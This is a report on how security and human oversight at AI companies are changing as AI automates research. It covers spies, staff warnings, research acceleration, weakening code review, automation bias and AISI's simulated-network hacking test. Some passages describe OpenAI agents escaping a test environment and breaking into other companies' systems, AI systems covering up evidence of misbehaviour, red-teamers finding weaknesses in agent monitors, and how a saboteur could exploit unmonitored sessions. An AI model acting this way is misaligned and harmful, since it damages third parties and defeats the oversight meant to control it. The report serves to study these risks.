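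That July, the Washington Post reported complaints from employees that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety. It isn't clear that the complaints changed how the company tested later models.

Any departing employee could have exposed the exit agreements, but only people close to the testing could have known it was rushed. If a company keeps its staff but shuts most of them out of sensitive research, very few will be able to tell whether a safety test was adequate, though plenty will still be able to object to their contracts.

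A company may also find it hard to distinguish a warning from a leak. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. By his account, he had shared a document about safety and security with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything he considered sensitive. He had earlier warned the board in a memo that the company's defences against theft by foreign states were far too weak. OpenAI denied firing him for raising concerns. A security team can't determine why someone sent a document from a log that shows only that it left the company.

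### Staff petitions and "Pacing the Frontier"

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage with AI. About a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in February 2025. The employees could protest because word of the project had spread inside the company. Word would have been less likely to spread if a small team and its AI agents had done the work.

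Early in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that both companies were then negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had even more support. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and Willison (2026) later put the number at 1,324. All of them worked at companies developing the most advanced AI. They asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

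Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, so it wasn't purely a protest by staff against their employers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi, quotes a statement from OpenAI that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress and that the company hoped to contribute to work on the tools for doing so. The letter got at least one large company to state a position in public, but it didn't commit any company to slowing down.

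A security incident had a more immediate effect. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Although signing the letter required no privileged access, a warning about automated research is more credible from people who see that research every day. A company that relied on 100 people and many agents would have few such people to sign a similar letter.

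### The cases nobody hears about

The known thefts are probably not typical, because an undetected spy leaves no public record. In 1960, only two of the five Manhattan Project spies in the table were publicly known, and even today's list may be incomplete. Forecasts such as Dean's start from a count of known spies, so their rates of compromise could be too low.

The small number of publicly known cases in AI companies isn't very reassuring either. Suppose ten spies were working in these companies, and each had a 10% chance of public exposure within three years. The chance that none would be exposed in that time is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

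The cases that come to light also probably involve the less careful thieves. Ding used his work laptop on a network that logged his transfers, kept uploading after he had started a rival company, and advertised that company to investors. If he had stopped in May 2023 and stayed quiet, Google might never have investigated him. A trained agent who memorised a page a week would leave much less evidence, so monitoring that catches people like Ding may do little against state-sponsored spies.

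The record of staff acting as a check is also incomplete. An engineer who spots a flaw in a safety test and persuades a manager to fix it has no reason to talk to a journalist. People mostly go public when internal channels have failed, so the public cases may understate how effective staff are. They also leave out employees who saw a problem and said nothing. Companies could fill part of this gap by using their own files to count how often a reviewer's objection delayed or changed a plan.

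## Company and code records of automation, access and review

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but these figures give little information about how many people have access to the work or how well anyone checks it. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues describe this voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven. Open-source projects provide some of the missing information, because anyone can look up whether a person reviewed a change to the code.

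### How much of the work AI does

AI systems wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in a 2026 interview that AI wrote 80% of the company's code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI wrote 75% of Google's new code and that engineers had approved it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin et al.) cites both statements.

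The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how many people a company needs. Suppose engineers wrote 1,000 lines a week before they had AI. If agents now write 800 of those lines, the engineers write 80% less. But if the engineers still write 1,000 lines and agents add another 4,000, the AI share is also 80%. In the second case, the company has five times as much code to review and just as many engineers who need access, so it loses oversight without the security benefit of fewer people having access.

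Anthropic's ratings of its research tasks are more informative. By those ratings, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, and Bodkin and colleagues report that it at least "collaborates" on more than 90%. That leaves roughly two thirds of the work at the level on Epoch AI's scale where a person still directs the AI closely and combines the pieces. That person has to see the pieces, so Anthropic probably could not yet shut its researchers out of most of its research.

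OpenAI and Google have described how widely they use AI, but without giving a comparable rating. OpenAI says that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and that agents able to run code help train, evaluate and secure future models. Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". Neither statement shows how much of the work people still do. Securing models is the kind of work where a compromised agent could do the most harm, and OpenAI's agents already take part in it.

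### How much faster the research has become

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

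The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, its use alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

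Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort, and because a gain for one employee doesn't translate directly into a gain for the company. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May, when it reviewed an earlier risk report. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

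The time engineers spend on other work also limits how much faster coding can speed up research. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and the other half planning, talking to colleagues and interpreting results. If AI made the coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, the engineer could finish at most twice as much work. Readers discussed this limit in response to an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, who was estimating research speed from Anthropic's code output. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his conclusion. For a twelvefold gain, tasks that AI doesn't speed up, such as deciding what to try next, must have taken less than a twelfth of the engineer's week. That is possible for someone who mostly writes code.

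METR's own estimate could also be too high or too low. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at research. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But if AI takes over more research tasks, progress could speed up further. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent this over the next 12 months, although its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

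An outsider who judged only by Anthropic's public models would have seen less of the acceleration. Anthropic put it at 1.7 times in its technical report on Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, which also read a private version of that report, thought the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers of the public version alone could not have checked this, which is an argument for giving some outsiders access even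 if that reduces secrecy.

Secrecy limited oversight in the investigation itself. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement.

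His second reason is serious, because a rival would want to steal a method that doubles the pace of research. However, the public now has METR's conclusion without most of the reasons for it, and Anthropic, the company METR was assessing, chose which reasons to remove. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether a conclusion depended on it. That is much better than having only the company's word, but another research group can't test METR's reasoning without seeing the data.

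### Whether fewer people have access

None of these figures is a count of people. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting researchers, and that fully autonomous contributions matter less. If that is right, the company doubled its pace while its researchers still did the work and presumably still had the access they needed.

This doesn't contradict Dean's forecast, in which the number of people with privileged access grows to 2,000 by December 2026 before it falls. Even an exact count for this year would test only the predicted rise. Chan and colleagues say the leading companies employ thousands of researchers, which is consistent with Dean's number but far too rough to show a change of a few hundred. It also doesn't separate researchers who can copy the weights from those who can't.

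Anthropic gave METR headcount data and an analysis that attributed its progress to specific members of staff. The analysis would be very useful for planning a cut in access. If 50 people were responsible for most of the important advances, the company might be able to remove access for many of the others without slowing down much. A spy could also use the analysis to choose whom to approach, so Anthropic has good reason to keep the names secret. Totals are less sensitive, and a company could report each quarter how many people can access the weights, how many can read the most valuable research, and what its AI agents can access.

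Counts of this kind need a reliable starting point. If an AI company starts counting only after its first big cut, it will be unable to show how much it achieved, as happened to the NSA.

Outsiders can count the people who contribute to open-source software. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public repositories (collections of code) belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that people can discuss and review before merging them into the main code. The last column of this table shows the number of pull requests from human accounts divided by the number of people who submitted them.

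| Quarter | Pull requests with detected AI use | People submitting | Active insiders | Pull requests per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 0% | 9,571 | 1,432 | 6.9 |
| October–December 2025 | 3% | 16,996 | 3,002 | 7.2 |
| January–March 2026 | 10% | 25,035 | 3,325 | 7.1 |
| April–June 2026 | 17% | 37,897 | 3,526 | 6.7 |

Insiders here are members, owners or collaborators of a repository. The 2024 figure for insiders is probably too low, because Bodkin and colleagues identified them mainly from later activity and missed people who had already left. Over the last three quarters in the table, the share of pull requests with detected AI use rose from 3% to 17%, the number of active insiders grew by 17%, and the number of people submitting changes more than doubled.

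The number of people in these projects did not fall as AI use grew. But the number of active repositories grew by 40% over the same period, so insiders per repository fell from about 3.6 to 3.1. AI may be helping the same people to look after more projects. Open-source projects also have no secrets to protect and usually welcome newcomers, while an AI company has strong reasons to keep outsiders out, so these numbers are not a basis for predicting what a company would do. They do suggest that access won't shrink unless somebody decides to reduce it.

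Outside reviewers add to the number of people with access. By October 2026, Anthropic had agreed to give six METR researchers the same level of access as employees, separately from the investigation of research speed. OpenAI has also committed to admitting outside evaluators. Six more people hardly affect the risk of espionage in a company with 2,000 privileged employees. Even in a company with 100, if each person has a 1% chance of being compromised, six more would raise the chance of at least one compromised person only from 63% to about 66%.

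That is a small drawback, but using reviewers also exposes a company to security weaknesses at their employer. An intelligence service that finds Anthropic too well defended might target a small non-profit instead. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

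Six people can also read only a limited amount of material. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects such a team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. He thinks the number of evaluators should grow as the models become more capable. Adding evaluators would also increase the number of people with access, which would counteract any reduction from having fewer employees.

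### How people review code in public projects

Bodkin and colleagues also measured how often people reviewed each other's work and how much they commented on it. They compared October 2025 through June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before agents that leave detectable traces were in use. They divided the changes into three groups. The first is changes from 42 "fleet" accounts, which each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter, usually a sign of automation tools. The other two are changes from everyone else, with and without signs of AI use.

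| Changes merged in June 2026 | Number | Reviewed by another person | The same, weighted by contributors | Comments per 1,000 lines | Share of the early 2024 comment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 33,535 | 79% | 78% | 1.82 | 46% |
| AI use detected | 9,697 | 71% | 78% | 1.44 | 36% |
| Fleet accounts | 7,781 | 20% | 44% | 0.80 | 20% |

In early 2024, changes from ordinary accounts received 3.96 comments per 1,000 lines. People reviewed 77% or 78% of those changes, so their review rate has barely changed since.

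In the third column, people appear to review AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, but the fourth column shows no gap. The third gives every change the same weight, so a repository that merges thousands of changes counts for much more than one that merges ten. The fourth weights each repository by its number of core contributors. Suppose one project has ten core contributors and reviews 80 of its 100 AI-assisted changes, while another has one core contributor and reviews 40 of 100. Counting changes gives a review rate of 60%, but weighting by contributors gives 76%. The gap in the third column probably comes from projects with few core contributors that merge many AI-assisted changes, while a typical team reviews AI-assisted work about as often as other work.

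The weighted figure is better for judging a typical team's habits, and the unweighted one for judging how much code is merged without a second person looking at it. Based on the monthly figures, people did not review about 12,000 of the 50,000 changes merged in the first quarter of 2024, and about 45,000 of the 145,000 merged in the second quarter of 2026. The overall review rate fell from 76% to 69%, mostly because fleet accounts grew from about 5% of merged changes to 15%. Those accounts produced well over a third of the unreviewed changes.

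Not all of this can be blamed on AI. Bodkin and colleagues defined fleet accounts by volume alone and did not check whether they used AI. People reviewed only about half of fleet changes even in early 2024. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter, the review rate was still between 42% and 53% in spring 2026, so the fall to 20% comes mainly from projects that were new or previously inactive. Many fleet changes may be routine updates that need little review.

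The fall in comments per line is harder to dismiss, since it appears in every group and persists in the 332 continuously active repositories. Most of it comes from longer changes. In early 2024, the average reviewed change from an ordinary account had about 370 lines and received 1.45 comments. By June 2026, changes received about 1.1 comments, roughly a quarter fewer, whether or not they showed signs of AI use. Their average length had risen to about 600 lines without such signs and 770 with them.

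The total number of comments people left on ordinary changes roughly doubled, from about 18,000 a month in early 2024 to nearly 37,000 in June 2026. Over the same period, the code in the changes they reviewed grew almost fivefold, from about 4.5 million lines a month to 21 million. In the terms used for the oversight gap, the amount of review needed grew more than twice as fast as the amount people did.

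That comparison oversimplifies by treating every line as needing equal attention. Bodkin and colleagues included automatically generated files and copied libraries in their line counts, and nobody needs to study those closely. AI tools may also fix small mistakes before a person sees the code, leaving less to comment on. A careful reader who found nothing wrong and someone who clicked "approve" after ten seconds would both leave no comments. However, the paper cites a 2014 study of three large software projects, in which participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release. The study long predates coding agents, but it is a reason not to dismiss a fall in comments as harmless.

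The comparison between AI-assisted and other changes is also imprecise, because the detection methods miss a lot of AI use. They rely on labels that tools attach to code, accounts that belong to coding agents, and characteristic names for branches (working copies of the code). OpenAI's Codex command-line tool leaves no label by default, and some ways of merging changes erase the labels. The true share of AI-assisted changes is therefore higher than 17%, and some of the changes in the first row of the table must have involved AI. Among 337 regular contributors, even those with no detected AI use were submitting 2.3 times as much code as in early 2024. If many of them were using AI without being detected, that would help explain why comments fell in both groups.

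Leading AI companies rely on AI much more heavily than these projects do, and their review may be better or worse. They can pay and require people to review code, which a volunteer project can't. But an employee may direct dozens of agents at once, and in the public data the accounts that produced the most changes got the least review. It is also easier to keep people involved in review than to keep them attentive. A company could truthfully report that people approve every change, as Google does for its AI-generated code, while each person spends less and less time on each line.

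### Staff who no longer read the code

Some employees say this has already happened. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal statement on AI risk, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He thought researchers were losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of work that models drive. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that there was no real choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read the first copy's output. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

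An Anthropic employee quoted in a company report described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, placed the company on step 3 of a ladder of AI adoption and said it was pushing toward step 4. On step 3, the safeguards are automatic reviews and limits on what agents receive, and people step in only when something looks wrong. On step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands run at a time.

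Four people can't show what is normal at companies with thousands of researchers. Bodkin and colleagues quote them because they illustrate a problem, and a researcher who still reads every line has little reason to post about it. But all four are well placed to know how their own teams work, and their accounts don't flatter their employers. Together with Anthropic's figure of 26% of work led by AI, these accounts make it hard to assume that someone at these companies understands a piece of code because it was approved.

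These accounts also affect the case for cutting access. If a researcher never opens the training code, the company could remove permission to read it and improve security without losing any review that is happening now. But the researcher could then no longer look inside when something breaks or a result seems wrong, which may be when human understanding is most valuable. Security teams have reason to remove permissions that people rarely use, so researchers who stop reading the code could lose access to it, and would then find it difficult to start again.

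Companies' published figures would not show such a decline. Anthropic and OpenAI both report how often people intervene in agents' work. An engineer might intervene after reading the code and finding a flaw, or might type "try again" after seeing a failed test, and both would count the same. Bodkin and colleagues found no leading company that publishes a measure of whether its staff understand what the agents have produced, so they propose that auditors question staff directly.

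### Watching agents with other models

If people don't read the code, automated monitors must do much of the checking. OpenAI runs a system that looks for signs of misalignment in the agents it uses internally. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking this system and found several new vulnerabilities. That March, METR had reported a similar result at Anthropic, where a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the company's agent monitoring and security.

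Two people found several weaknesses in three weeks, which suggests that a capable attacker or agent could find some too. The tests don't show how often the monitors miss real misbehaviour, because the testers were deliberately looking for weak points. Giving outsiders access also improved the companies' security, because the testers told them about flaws they might not have found themselves.

How much a monitor protects a company depends on how much of the agents' activity it covers, how soon it reacts, and whether its alerts reach a person who can judge them. Suppose agents run a million sessions a week and the monitor covers 99% of them. The other 10,000 go unwatched, and a saboteur who could identify those sessions would use them. A monitor that reports half an hour after a session ends could stop faulty code from reaching the next training run, but it would be too late to stop an agent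 that had already sent a file out of the company.

Suppose the monitor flags one session in a thousand, and a person needs ten minutes to judge each alert. Four full-time employees could handle the roughly 1,000 alerts a week. If five sessions a week involved real misbehaviour and the monitor flagged four of them, the employees would see about 250 alerts for each real case. This small team could oversee a very large number of agents, as long as its members stayed alert through hundreds of false alarms and knew enough about the research to recognise the real case. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company's claim that it monitors nearly all agent activity is not enough to establish that its oversight works.

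The records that monitors rely on also need protecting. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should treat the tools for observing agents as critical to security. If an agent can edit its own log, a person who later reviews it may see nothing wrong.

On 20 October, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings. Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, is that METR questioned the methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

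A finding of low risk is less reassuring if the company's methods for assessing risk are in doubt, because the same methods might miss a later increase. The finding may also soon be out of date, since Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to.

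## Controlled experiments on human checking and AI intrusion

A company can count the AI-written changes its staff approved, but not the mistakes they missed. In an experiment, researchers can estimate how often people miss mistakes by planting some and counting how many go unnoticed. They can also randomly assign people to work with or without AI, which makes it easier to tell whether AI changed what people understood.

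### Learning a new tool with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a code library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in a fellowship programme there. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a random half could use a chat assistant that was able to write the full solution to both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

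The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than the group without AI, a gap that Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. The sample was small, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter as large to nearly twice as large. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

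The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors) and smallest on questions about reading code. This may be because the median person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the median AI user ran into one. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. If the pattern holds up, it matters for oversight because a supervisor has to debug an agent's work when it goes wrong.

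The AI users' scores varied greatly with how they used the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
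| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The two people who had the assistant write code and then asked about it took four and a half minutes longer than those who just pasted in the answer, and scored more than twice as high. If the questions caused the difference, a company could preserve a lot of understanding with about a quarter more time. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so those who asked questions may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio.

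More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior in its summary. People without AI did better at every level of experience. Like the participants, researchers at AI companies have to learn unfamiliar tools, but they have months to do it and their jobs depend on it. They also use agents that do far more of the work than a chat assistant does, and Shen and Tamkin expect this to reduce learning further.

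The experiment measured how well people learn something new and did not test how quickly experts forget existing skills. A researcher who wrote training code by hand for years might supervise agents well for a long time, while someone hired this year might never learn enough to do so. In that case, a company's oversight would weaken slowly as experienced staff left.

Other research has mostly found similar effects. In a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help did worse once they no longer had it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among those who had competed in the most selective contests. Leading AI companies hire many of these elite competitors, so their researchers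 may be less affected than the average programmer. The study was observational, so it couldn't establish that AI caused the slower improvement.

Shen and Tamkin's early trials also suggest that a company testing whether its staff understand their work can't rely on just telling them not to use AI. In the first trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. For the main experiment, the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and watched screen recordings.

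### Automation bias

Even someone who knows enough to find a mistake may not look for it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. This bias leads to two kinds of error: people may miss a problem because the system didn't warn them, or follow the system's advice when it is wrong.

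Much of the early research concerned pilots. By 1996, when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues wrote *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, computers could fly an aircraft, choose a fuel-efficient route and diagnose faults. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites experimental work by Mosier's group from that year as showing that people who feel accountable for a decision check more and show less automation bias.

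It may be hard to make people feel accountable, however. In a later experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, professional pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Placing extra demands on some pilots to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, according to the paper's abstract, but careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. A company that puts a reviewer's name on every change therefore can't assume that the reviewer will read it more closely.

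The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected warning signs that had not been there. If reviewers do the same, a company can't find out how well they checked something just by asking them afterwards.

Checking an agent's work in AI research is likely to take more effort than checking an autopilot, which gives people more reason to skip it. A pilot can compare the autopilot's behavior with other instruments, while a researcher who doubts an agent's account of an experiment may have only the agent's own logs to look at, or may have to rerun the experiment.

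### How many errors reviewers catch

Human reviewers missed most errors long before AI wrote any of the work they checked. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into a scientific manuscript. Training the reviewers helped little.

Several experiments gave AI systems similar tests. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on known bugs from real software projects. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) used short programs with planted bugs, including some that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular industry.

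| Experiment | What AI systems reviewed | Share of known errors they found |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak | Psychology papers | 30% to 71% for each system, 93% for all of them together |
| *CR-Bench-v2* | Proposed changes to code | About a third for the best systems |
| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Proposed changes, with the surrounding code to explore | Rose from 47.7% as models improved, but stayed below 80% |
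| *The Specification as Quality Gate* | Short programs | 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model |

The best of these rates are well above those of the human peer reviewers, but the people and the AI systems did not review the same work. Litvak also didn't count false alarms, and a system that flagged every sentence would have found most of the errors. A system can also raise few false alarms and still miss most defects. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects.

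Results from the two tests on real software may differ so much because two of the three systems in *CR-Bench-v2* couldn't run code or use tools, while the agents in the other test could explore and experiment. An AI company would give its reviewing agents those tools, and probably a newer model, so the higher figure is the better guide. But people had already found all the bugs in that test, so it doesn't measure how well agents find bugs that people miss. The agents also did worse on larger changes, and changes in public AI projects have been getting longer.

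The kinds of error that AI reviewers missed may matter more than the overall rate. In Litvak's experiment, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which he had created by deleting information from a paper. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to know what should be there. In AI research, an omission could be a safety test that nobody ran.

Unwritten rules cause a similar problem. One of the planted bugs in *The Specification as Quality Gate* ordered aircraft maintenance only when a part had passed both its hour and flight-cycle limits, when either should have been enough. The code looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the rule. A research team will have unwritten rules too, such as not trusting a particular test because some of its answers got into the training data. If the only person who knows this loses access, the remaining reviewers, whether people or AI systems,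 may accept a misleading result. The company could have that person write the rule down first, but that would create another document that a spy could steal.

Adding AI reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. Litvak's systems together found 93 errors, while the best one alone found 71. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that made the same mistakes so often that it was only about as effective as two independent judges. If each reviewer catches 40% of errors, nine independent reviewers will together catch 99%, while two will catch 64%. A company that uses nine copies of its own model as reviewers may be much closer to 64%.

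AI can also help a human reviewer instead of replacing one. In an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automated review to start from. Those who had one found a larger number of minor problems, but not of serious ones. Today's tools are much better, so the result may be out of date, but it suggests that companies should count serious errors separately when testing such tools.

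Developers may look longer at code they believe an AI system wrote. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled code, but their eye movements were no more thorough. The researchers didn't measure whether participants found more bugs. Participants had up to ten minutes to review each file of about 77 lines. An engineer who supervises dozens of agents couldn't give every change that much time, and a label would mean little at a company where AI writes most of the code.

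Experts who judge an AI reviewer may end up relying on AI themselves. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several were impressed that the AI reviewers had opened the authors' code, which they said human reviewers wouldn't do. But one scientist who hadn't read all the code still thought an AI reviewer was right about it, and in another comment, a scientist reported using Claude Code to check the AI's claim.

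All these experiments concern honest mistakes. Researchers have also found that models sometimes deliberately deceive the people overseeing them, so reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of sabotage than of honest mistakes.

Chan and colleagues noted in March that it is unclear how often errors introduced by AI get past human reviewers inside the companies. The low human detection rates have mixed implications for cutting staff. If reviewers catch only a third of serious errors, a company loses less by removing some reviewers than if they caught 80%. But it starts with less oversight than its approval figures suggest, and the people who know its unwritten rules may be more important to keep than the rest.

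### Breaking into a simulated company

The most important recent security experiment tested whether an AI model could take over a company's network without human help. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had done this on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network it had built. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that in April a model had for the first time completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger defences, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in.

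The simulated company did sensitive commercial research and kept its research systems separate from its office systems. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no other guidance, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

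Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the older one in all 11 that it completed. If the newer model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, the chance of 12 successes in 12 attempts would be less than one in twenty. Success rates on other networks could be very different.

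Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be at a real AI company:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, to notice the attack and respond.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details.
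- One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest security updates.

The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review its design, warned that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate test on real software and hardware, in which the older of the two models solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "elite" category.

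But AISI gave the models no human help, and it thinks a bigger budget or expert guidance could improve the results. The safeguards may not protect companies for long. The National Cyber Security Centre expects models with similar abilities and freely downloadable weights to appear during 2027, and anyone who downloads such a model can try to remove its safeguards. In July, AISI found that one downloadable model matched the best models from four months earlier on a set of narrower hacking tasks.

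### What an attacker still needs people for

RAND gives its weakest class of attacker a budget of $1,000, enough for five typical runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at $168 each. The $168 covers moving from a position inside the network to control of the research systems, which used to take skilled people. It doesn't cover getting into the network, obtaining a model without safeguards or avoiding the security team, so it doesn't follow that an amateur could now rob an AI company.

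That could change whom a spy agency recruits. When an attack requires privileged access to the research files, the agency has to recruit someone who already has it. If an AI model can carry out the rest of the attack from any starting point inside the network, a receptionist who plugs in a device may be enough. The agency may not need to recruit anyone if a fraudulent email gets it the same starting point.

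This makes reducing privileged access less effective. If a company has 3,000 people on its network and each has a 0.1% chance of giving an attacker a way in, there is a 95% chance that at least one does. In this example, 200 of them have privileged access, and each of those 200 has a 0.5% chance of leaking secrets directly. The table shows the chance of a theft by either route, assuming the two are independent.

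| Chance that an attacker inside the network reaches the research systems | Risk with 200 privileged people | Risk with 100 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65% | 42% | 23 percentage points |
| 50% | 81% | 68% | 13 percentage points |

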